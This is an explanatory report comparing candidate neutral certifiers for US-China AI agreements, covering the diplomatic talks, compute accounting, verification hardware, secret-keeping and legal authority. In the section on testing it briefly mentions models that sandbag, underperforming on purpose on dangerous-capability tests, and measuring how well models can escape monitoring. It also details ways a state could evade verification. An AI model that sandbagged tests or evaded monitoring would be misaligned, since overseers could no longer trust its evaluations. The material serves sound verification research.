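# Who could certify US and Chinese AI programs? The candidate neutral intermediaries compared

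## What would a neutral certifier do, and why might Washington and Beijing want one?

Arms control agreements usually include a way for each party to verify that the others comply. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missiles by satellite and later sent inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Nothing comparable exists for artificial intelligence. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began new official talks about the technology's dangers in 2026, and some researchers and company leaders want them to promise each other limits or safeguards. Each government would then need proof that the other was keeping its promises.

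A certifier could supply that proof. Here, a certifier is a third party that examines a frontier AI program and tells both governments whether an agreed statement about it is true. A frontier AI program comprises the data centres, staff and models that a company or state uses to build its most capable AI. The candidates for certifier include a new IAEA-style agency, Switzerland, Singapore, the international network of government AI safety institutes, United Nations bodies and private auditing firms.

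### Why either government might want one

Each side worries that the other is secretly ahead or would cheat on a deal. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Before the September talks, Washington also feared a future Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. A government that cannot see into the other's program has to plan for the bad case, and a certificate it trusted would let it plan for a less dangerous one.

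A state also has a reason to want its own AI program inspected. If one government comes to think that its rival is months away from a system that would give it a lasting military advantage, it has a motive to sabotage or even bomb the rival's data centres while it still can. A state with no such project would want to prove that it has none, but its own assurance is worth little, since a state that did have the project would offer the same assurance.

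These motives do not always hold. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy outlet, examines a model agreement under which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance. Both would plausibly want this warning if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a short lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency race to catch up would harm them more than secrecy would help them. But if a large enough lead is decisive, a state that believes it can win has good reason to hide its work, and even a competent certifier cannot remove that incentive.

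The US and China each have reason to keep the other's inspectors out, because their laboratories hold what the other side wants. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists some of the barriers that went up within a few months. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and in July it still limited the strongest of them to approved American users. If the US government will not let foreigners use a model, it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into the building where the company trained it.

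The suspicion runs both ways. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, has Washington accusing China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Beijing accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly of the AI industry. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites Chinese state media to the effect that the United States has confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would look to many in Beijing like part of that blockade. (The two countries could still inspect each other without a third party, as the nuclear powers did, and that alternative has its own record.)

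### Certification, step by step

An invented example shows what the work would involve. Call it the test certificate:

> No training run above 10^26 operations began at this data centre this quarter without the agreed safety tests.

No government has proposed this wording. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and 10^26 is the number of arithmetic operations in it. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about three thousand years to complete that many, while ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would take about four months.

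The two governments have to write the agreed statement before any certifier can start work. Even this short sentence leaves several things undefined. A developer could split one large run into two that each stay under the limit, so the agreement must define a single run. It must also say what the tests are and when they happen. Nobody can test a finished model before the run that creates it, so the tests would have to cover something that already exists, such as an earlier model or the security of the site. The statement also covers only one data centre, so it could be true even if the same company trained a larger model somewhere else. A useful agreement would therefore need a list of sites and some reason to believe that the list is complete.

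The certifier's staff then need access to the evidence needed to check the statement, such as the site, records of what the chips did, and people who can explain those records. The host will want to limit this access so that inspectors can check one fact without seeing everything around it, an arrangement inspectors call managed access.

The staff then examine the evidence for the test certificate, which states that no run above the limit began without the agreed tests. A single violation is enough to disprove that statement, but to prove it, the certifier has to account for what the chips were doing all quarter. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this uneven burden of proof among the field's main challenges, along with the trade-off between transparency and security.

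The certifier reports the same finding to both governments at the same time. Besides "true" and "false", it must be able to answer "we could not tell", and the parties should agree in advance what follows from that answer, because a state with something to hide would much rather obstruct an inspector than receive a finding of "false".

Last, the two governments and the certifier need a way to settle disputes. The inspected state may say that the certifier's staff misread a log, or the other government may say that they missed a building. A workable agreement would specify who hears the complaint, whether a second team repeats the examination, and how long the process may take. The two governments decide what to do about a proven violation. The certifier has no power to punish anyone, and it gives no opinion on whether a model is safe beyond what the agreed statement covers.

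### Four criteria for a certifier

A candidate has to do well on four criteria: technical competence, perceived neutrality in Washington and in Beijing, security against espionage, and legal authority. Here is how they apply to the test certificate.

| Criterion | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | The staff can work out for themselves whether a run above the limit took place, and would notice falsified records | The staff have to take the operator's word for what the chips did |
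| Perceived neutrality | Each government would accept a finding that it did not like | Either government would dismiss an unwelcome finding as the other side's work |
| Security against espionage | Nobody learns more from the inspection than the agreed answer | A model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its design or the site's weak points leak through an inspector or a hacked laptop |
| Legal authority | Binding law lets the certifier enter, see the records and report, and the host cannot cancel this at will | The certifier comes by invitation, and the host can shut the door when a visit becomes awkward |

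Perceived neutrality is different from legal neutrality, and a country can have one without the other. A legally neutral state undertakes to stay out of other countries' wars, and so out of military alliances. Whether officials in Washington and Beijing would believe its inspectors depends on such things as where the country buys its chips, whose sanctions it applies and which intelligence services it works with. Algeria had no special status of neutrality when it brokered the 1981 accords that ended the Iran hostage crisis, but both Washington and Tehran trusted it, at least for that purpose.

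The criteria also conflict, because people learn to evaluate frontier models by working closely with the companies that build them, which makes the other side trust them less. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this problem at CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but that expertise also ties it to American assessments of Chinese models, some of them politicised, and makes it an awkward diplomatic counterpart.

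### Where the talks stand

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Accounts differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into trade complaints. According to the Asia Society's analysis, both delegations came from general diplomatic and security offices that lacked technical capacity and had no authority over frontier models. Later that year, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the AI talks then lapsed.

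Presidents Trump and Xi revived talks on AI between their governments at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, afterwards spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue. In September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan but kept chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry counted an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

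The two governments formalized the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington at the end of that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their statements, which are nearly identical. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, where China promised it "in" November.

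People involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been too short in September (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). They said Chinese negotiators wanted to use the November round to work on a common classification of AI risks and on rules for which incidents a side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. In a speech on 10 November covered by *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

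It is unclear whether the November round took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as scheduled for that month. As of early December, no ministry or news outlet appears to have reported that the negotiators met or agreed on anything.

The two presidents met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. A certifier could not check compliance with the agreement as it stands, because "involved" might mean that an officer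 approves each strike or that an officer once approved the software.

Neither government appears to have proposed or rejected a third-party certifier for AI. The AI passages of the September texts do not mention the idea, and it is not among the Chinese negotiators' wishes for November. The only signs of their views are indirect. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology. A narrow bilateral deal with an outside examiner is not global regulation, but Trump might well regard a new world agency as a form of it.

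So far, the two sides have a channel through which each reports on itself. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. The same applies to governments, which have at least as much reason as developers to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

### How much should the talks attempt?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should be limited in scope. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test models for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt safeguards because it saw their value, not in exchange for concessions, and whether or not the other followed. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow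 from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, China's open-source models, Chinese access to American models, a binding treaty and even shared norms. They might eventually cover red lines, once the exchanges had built "a minimum level of trust".

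On this plan there is nothing to certify. If neither side's conduct is a condition of the other's, neither needs proof of it.

Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, would seek agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander argue partly against him, and they also think the analyst Paul Triolo goes too far in hoping for a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* goes further still, arguing that verification would let both countries slow down without naive trust. It reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An article in Lawfare makes a similar case for a treaty, on the ground that cryptographic methods could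 show compliance without giving up secrets. Interest extends beyond the West, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has both Chinese and Western authors. It examines how to turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that can be checked, though it grants that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments must build trust before they can bargain, while advocates of verification see the lack of trust as the whole reason to verify. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman describes the setting of the dialogue as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest." If that is right, building trust first may take a very long time. The earlier attempt to do so produced one meeting and one declaration.

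The modest camp has the stronger argument about the near term, however. Everything the governments agreed on AI in 2026 fits its description of an exchange of views, and demanding limits can itself create ill will. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would need China's cooperation and for continued limits on China's chip purchases. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering".

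A more practical obstacle, according to the Asia Society's analysts, is that in both countries the people who can evaluate frontier models are not the ones with authority. The analysts expect one to two years of work to yield a loose set of technical channels and confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty. A certifier's report would face the same obstacle, since someone in each capital has to be able to both understand it and act on it.

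Some of the work would serve either camp. For example, Chinese negotiators wanted a common definition of a major risk from the November round. Experts need one before they can compare their tests, and a certifier needs one because it cannot check a statement whose words mean different things in Washington and Beijing.

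## What would it have to measure, and how could secrets be protected?

The test certificate is one sentence long, but a certifier would have to establish five facts before signing it: how many AI chips the data centre holds, what they computed during the quarter, which model the work produced, which tests that model passed, and whether the host has other, undeclared sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the work similarly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The host declares its chips and what it used them for. The certifier then checks that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips went undeclared.

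A violator needs only one gap in the certifier's checks. If a certifier has a 90% chance of catching a false log but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a careful violator will build the secret data centre, and the chance of detection will be 30%.

To close the gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole job.

| Layer | How it works | What stands in the way |
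|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip runs only approved system software and logs traces of its work | A capable state could probably hack today's versions, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips send each other, for comparison with the declared work | The method of analysis is unfinished, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
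| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments give a separate estimate of how much the chips computed | Estimates are rough, and checking them takes a computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Everyone who knows may be loyal |
| Interviews | The certifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
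| National intelligence | Each government uses its own agents and intercepts | A third party can hardly check what an intelligence agency tells it |

The verification layers that rely on people could start soon, but those that rely on hardware will probably remain possible to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems. If layers fail independently, two that each catch half of all violations would together catch three-quarters. But a state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens whistleblowing and interviews at the same time.

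### Counting the chips

Inspectors could count chips today without new technology, if the host let foreigners into its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed.

A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places, because the delay limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply comes back within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That is precise enough to tell Shanghai from California but does not reveal the building, which a host may want to keep secret. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can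 make a chip in one country appear to be in another. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

### Accounting for a quarter's work

The number of chips at a site sets an upper limit on how much computation it could have done. The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run actually uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% is a more realistic share than 100%. At that share, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second together perform 4 × 10^18 a second. They need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days, to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips need about 29 days.

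A site needs about 32,000 chips to finish such a run within one quarter, but a smaller site can still start one. After its first quarter, the run on 10,000 chips would have used less than a third of the 10^26 operations, and its records would look the same as those of a smaller, permitted run. Since the test certificate covers any run that "began" in the quarter, the certifier would have to know how large the host intended the run to be. It would be easier to certify that no run passed 10^26 without the tests.

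A certifier can use the same arithmetic to work out how much unexplained computing it can tolerate. In three months, a site with 100,000 chips performs about 3 × 10^26 operations, so a prohibited run would take up roughly a third of its capacity, which is hard to overlook. At a site with a million chips, the same run would take up about 3%.

The certifier would begin with the host's own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job, including the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, who ran it, and the code or model involved. A third-party auditor would check the company's summary. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme for companies that agree to slow down, and they judge the basic version too weak to withstand the pressure to cheat that a slowdown would create. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If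 a certifier achieved the same accuracy, a site with about 530,000 chips could still hide one complete run of 10^26 operations each quarter within the margin of error.

Logs can also be false. A certifier can test them by picking pieces of the declared work at random, repeating them from a saved starting point, and checking whether the results match. If 1% of the logged work is false, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding none of it. The certifier needs the same 300 checks whether the site is large or small.

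But re-running requires a computer that the host will trust with its code, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem that a host might write code or data that passes the check while doing something other than what it declared. Sampling from a log cannot reveal work that the host left out of it, so the certifier also needs a separate measure of total work, such as power use. Converting power use into a number of operations requires a good model of how efficiently each job should run, which researchers do not yet have. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could show what kind of job a determined state was running.

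Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting what the chips can do. Training a model across many chips requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires very little. A host could wire chips together in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The groups could serve customers but could not easily join a large training run. They think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, and the certifier would never need to see any code. However, the restriction would weaken as methods of training across distant sites improve, which they expect to happen.

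Estimates of how soon the hardware could be ready vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* says new features inside chips are years away, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace a large part of the world's chips. Its Oxford-led team thinks companies could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing one such device, a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks its memory against the declared work, would take just under two years. Scher and Thiergart's estimate seems safer, since the Oxford-led team itself sees many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of installing network devices at scale. The team judges that rules on data centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

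### Which model, and which tests?

Since the agreed tests have to use an existing model, the certifier must make sure the host has supplied the right one. The host could submit a weaker or better-behaved model and hide the real one.

A cryptographic commitment guards against this. The host runs the model file through a function that produces a short string of characters, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint. The host gives the certifier the fingerprint when training ends. Months later, the certifier can compute the fingerprint of the model under test and compare the two. If the host also provides fingerprints of copies saved during training, the certifier can re-run the training between two of those copies and confirm that the declared process leads from one to the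 next.

Fingerprinting is a mature technology. It is harder to confirm that the host fingerprinted the model it actually uses. To do that, the certifier would need either trustworthy features inside the chips or network devices that record fingerprints of everything passing through.

The tests are the least mature part. A dangerous-capability test can show that a model is able to help with a biological weapon, but a low score doesn't show that it is unable to, because the model may have needed better instructions or may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Too few tests are also hard enough. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that developers used to cite low scores as evidence that their models had not reached dangerous thresholds, but by early 2026 models were scoring too high on many of the tests for that. A certifier could therefore truthfully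 report that a model took the agreed tests, and both governments would still learn very little about the danger.

The host must not see the questions in advance, or it could train the model to pass. The Oxford team recommends that both sides should know exactly how the testing system works, but only the certifier should know the questions.

### Sites that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart would look for missing chips before looking for covert data centres, which may be hard to spot, especially if a developer can spread one training run over many modest sites. Few factories make the chips, so a certifier could record each one as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared site. Satellite images and public information about power supplies and construction can supplement these records.

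For a US-China deal, the certifier would need access to both countries' supply chains, since it could not tell from Nvidia's sales records how many AI chips Huawei had made. Chips that left the factory before the agreement began are also a problem, because their owners would have to declare them and some may have been smuggled.

The certifier therefore has to rely on people to learn whether undeclared sites exist, which is the fact that matters most to a suspicious government. An engineer who has worked at such a site can expose it with one message. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues seem closer to the truth for a secret military project, since a state can staff it with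 a few people it trusts.

### Models below the limit

Even a perfect count of operations could miss important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. If a data centre had trained only models from this group, its test certificate would have been true even if nobody had tested them.

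Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* tracks this "software efficiency" by comparing models' capabilities with the computation used to train them. Any fixed limit on computation therefore covers fewer dangerous models each year.

Part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan's data show how much this stage can add. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equal after the first stage, pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of the model producing answers, which Dean and Larsen's scheme counts as "internal inference", along with ordinary use by staff. A certifier who added up only the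 jobs labelled as training would miss this computing. The thin-link restriction would also miss some of it, because groups of chips that can answer customers can also produce practice answers.

The disclosure set off an argument about whether agreements based on counting computation can work. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for most such proposals and noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic said "most" models, so its strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov guesses that recent improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then take 10^26, which is the limit. On this view, the important figure is how much computation the dangerous abilities require, and nobody outside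 the companies knows it.

If the governments lowered the limit to 10^25 operations, the certifier would have to watch many more sites, because about 3,200 chips could finish a run of that size within a quarter. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activity that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and 10^25 is near the bottom of that range. A much lower limit would need methods they do not offer.

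The agreement could instead use other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan sees merit in the measure but warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much of the work on the next model is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing how the company divides its computing between purposes, with outside evaluators checking the numbers.

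All of these would require more access to a company than counting operations would. A computation limit is still worth having, since the certifier can use it to decide which sites and runs to look at first. But the tests are the part of the test certificate that bears on safety, and they should also apply to any model that performs above an agreed level, however little computation it took.

### What a spy could take

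The more a certifier sees, the more it can leak. A model's weights are the most obvious target for theft, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up only one terabyte and fit on a drive that a visitor could hide in a pocket.

Training methods are smaller still. An engineer might be able to explain in a few sentences an idea that took a laboratory a year to find, and an inspector could memorize it. A site's layout would help an enemy sabotage it, although Baker and colleagues point out that this risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. Lists of known weaknesses may be the most dangerous documents at the site, because they show which attacks it cannot yet stop. The results of a dangerous-capability test may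 also show how to get a model to help with a weapon.

A spy agency could recruit an inspector or place its own officer on the certifier's staff, so how the certifier recruits and pays inspectors matters. The agency could also hide a transmitter in a measuring device or infect a laptop. A report with a detailed explanation of its finding could give away too much. The certifier's own network would hold information about both countries' programs, so an intruder might learn more there than at any single data centre.

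Russia tried this last route against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague that checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a rented car beside the OPCW's headquarters. They had an antenna and other equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch military intelligence caught them in the act and expelled them, and the Dutch government made the case public that October. Russia denied wrongdoing.

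The OPCW was then analysing the nerve agent from an attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia. It was also investigating a suspected chemical attack by Russia's ally Syria in Douma. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland, and Dutch officials believed their next target was a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW.

The operation against the OPCW shows that a state under inspection will take considerable risks to infiltrate the inspectorate, and that outside laboratories become targets too. Dutch counter-intelligence stopped the operation, so it does not show how much a spy could steal. An AI certifier would also depend on its host country for protection, and it would hold secrets worth far more money.

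### Keeping the secrets in

Managed access, which limits what inspectors can see, is the simplest way to protect secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to rooms the inspectors pick at random. In an AI data centre, inspectors might leave their phones at the door, walk an agreed route with an escort, and open only racks they had picked at random. The random choice is essential, because a host that decides what inspectors see can hide a violation. Managed access works well for counting chips but badly for checking what they computed, because somebody has to look at the code.

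With an information barrier, a machine reads the secret data and the inspector sees only the result. Nuclear inspectors need this too, because a warhead's radiation reveals its design. British and Norwegian scientists jointly built a detector that reads the radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or red light.

The nearest equivalent for AI is confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips. The host and the certifier first agree on a program and inspect its code. The host then supplies its model in encrypted form, and the certifier supplies its test questions in the same way. The chip decrypts both only for that program, runs it, and releases a signed result. The host never sees the questions, and the certifier never sees the model. To stop the questions from drawing out secrets, the program can limit its output to "pass" or "fail" and refuse access to individual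 weights. If a barrier let out 1,000 bytes a day, a terabyte of weights would take more than two million years to leak. (A training method that fits in a few sentences could escape in a day, so the limit on output has to be much tighter than the weights alone would require.)

The technique has had at least one real trial, though only among partners. Baker and colleagues cite a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, and the Oxford team puts resistance to very sophisticated attacks first on its list of research needs.

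Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host will fear that the certifier's device contains a hidden transmitter, and the certifier will fear that the host's device reports whatever the host wants. One precaution is to bring several identical units, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest. This works for simple devices but not well for advanced chips, because inspectors would have to destroy a chip to check its whole structure, and even then the check is difficult. The Oxford team therefore prefers separate, narrow-purpose devices that older, less secret factories could make while both sides watch. Shih and colleagues discuss how to organise verification research that both countries can trust. That research would have to begin well before any equipment was installed.

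The most ambitious defence combines all of these. The Oxford team proposes a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement build, maintain and guard together, solely for running sensitive checks. It would work like this:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the host's data centre and in the neutral one, and then monitor it continuously.
2. As the host trains and runs its models, the chips or the network devices record fingerprints of the code, data and models.
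3. When a check is due, the host sends the real files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
4. The neutral data centre computes their fingerprints and compares them with the recorded ones, which exposes any substitution.
5. The certifier adds its secret tests, and the computers run them on the host's files.
6. Only the result leaves the building.

The result on the test certificate could be just "true", "false" or "we could not tell". The certifier's staff would never handle the model, so a corrupt inspector would have much less to sell.

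Nobody has built such a data centre, and the Oxford team says researchers still need to produce a realistic plan for one. It would also hold rival powers' most valuable files in one place, so a single successful attack could do more damage than years of ordinary spying. That is a reason to send it small samples wherever these are enough and to keep whole models there only briefly. If an unclear result means a human expert has to look at the files, much of the protection is lost.

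Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A certifier that started work next year could check much of the test certificate, but only with the kind of access that Washington and Beijing are now trying to prevent.

### The weaknesses announced in December

Many of these defences rely on cryptography, some of which has just become less secure. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that American companies had made discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint notice from three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026)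 and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, but said that the newer US standards, written to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

Commitments probably survive. One of the newer standards builds its signatures from the same kind of fingerprint function that a commitment uses, so it would almost certainly be affected if those functions had failed.

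Signatures and encryption are more of a worry. A chip with confidential computing proves what it is running by signing a message, often with a key based on elliptic curves, an older branch of cryptography that the companies neither named nor cleared. If someone could forge those signatures, a host could fake a clean result or, if the certifier had caught it, claim that the damning record was a forgery. A spy who recorded an encrypted model on its way to the neutral data centre could also store the copy and decrypt it later.

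Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. A new certifier could use those standards from the start. Chips already in data centres are harder to update if the old method is built into the hardware, which strengthens the case for separate devices that engineers can replace.

The political damage may outlast the technical problem. The US government and two American companies know which algorithms are weak but have not told the public. Until they do, Chinese officials have good reason to suspect any verification device that relies on the older cryptography, since Washington might be able to read its messages or forge its results. American officials have reason to worry too, because the companies point out that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. A certifier could reduce the suspicion by protecting each message with two unrelated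 methods, one chosen by each government, so that an attacker would have to break both.

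## What law would let a certifier in?

Even if both governments trusted a certifier's equipment, its inspectors would need legal permission to enter a laboratory. Under current law, an inspector who read a laboratory's training records and reported on them to a rival government could commit an offence in either country. The law would therefore have to give the certifier a right of entry, protect its staff and files, allow it to receive controlled technology, and require each government to act on the result.

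The right of entry has to bind the owner of the data centre, which in the United States is usually a private company. An agreement between two governments to allow inspections does not normally oblige a company to admit inspectors by itself, so each government also needs domestic law that does.

A certifier's staff and files need protection from the host's police and courts, because a state that expected a finding of "false" could otherwise arrest the inspector or seize the notes. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the same protection from arrest as diplomats, and also protects their papers, samples and approved equipment. A 1946 convention that both the United States and China have joined protects United Nations officials from prosecution over their official acts and the UN's archives from any search. The US president can grant similar immunities by order to other international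 organisations that the country has formally joined, and can revoke them the same way. Employees of a private firm have no such protection.

Immunity also protects a spy on the certifier's staff. The usual remedies are for the host to expel the inspector or for the head of the organisation to waive the immunity. The engineers who answer the inspectors' questions have no immunity. Export and secrecy laws punish people who reveal secrets as well as people who take them, so the law must authorise the engineers' answers in advance.

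The agreement could require governments to act on a finding without requiring them to punish anyone. For example, each government might have to answer a finding of "false" within ten days and halt the training run until the dispute is over. Each government would then need the legal power to make a company halt training.

### Treaty, executive agreement, contract or invitation

| Form | Whom it binds | How a later government could end it |
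|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Both states, under international law. Two-thirds of the US senators voting must approve | By formal notice, usually three months to a year ahead |
| Executive agreement | Both states, under international law. The president makes it alone or with a majority in both houses of Congress | By notice, and more easily if the president made it alone |
| Contract | The certifier and the company, which can sue each other | By forbidding the company to carry it out |
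| Voluntary invitation | Nobody | By withdrawing it, at any time |

A treaty may not last. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president may end a treaty without the Senate's consent, and presidents have since done so several times. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, about as long as one test certificate covers. Such notice would at least warn the other side, and any American statute passed to carry out the treaty would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

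An executive agreement can settle serious matters, as the 1981 hostage accords with Iran did, and the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to carry out those accords. But a president acting alone cannot normally override a statute or create a new kind of search warrant, and a certifier may need both.

Promises that rest on one president's policy are weaker still. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, not a binding agreement. Trump left it in 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. A favourable certificate therefore does not protect a deal that a new government dislikes. AI policy has changed just as quickly. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes how Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on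 AI soon after taking office.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, must ratify any agreement that conflicts with existing statutes. An agreement to show foreigners protected data would probably need ratification. The committee would ratify it quickly if China's leaders wanted it, but the leaders could also abandon the agreement with little public warning.

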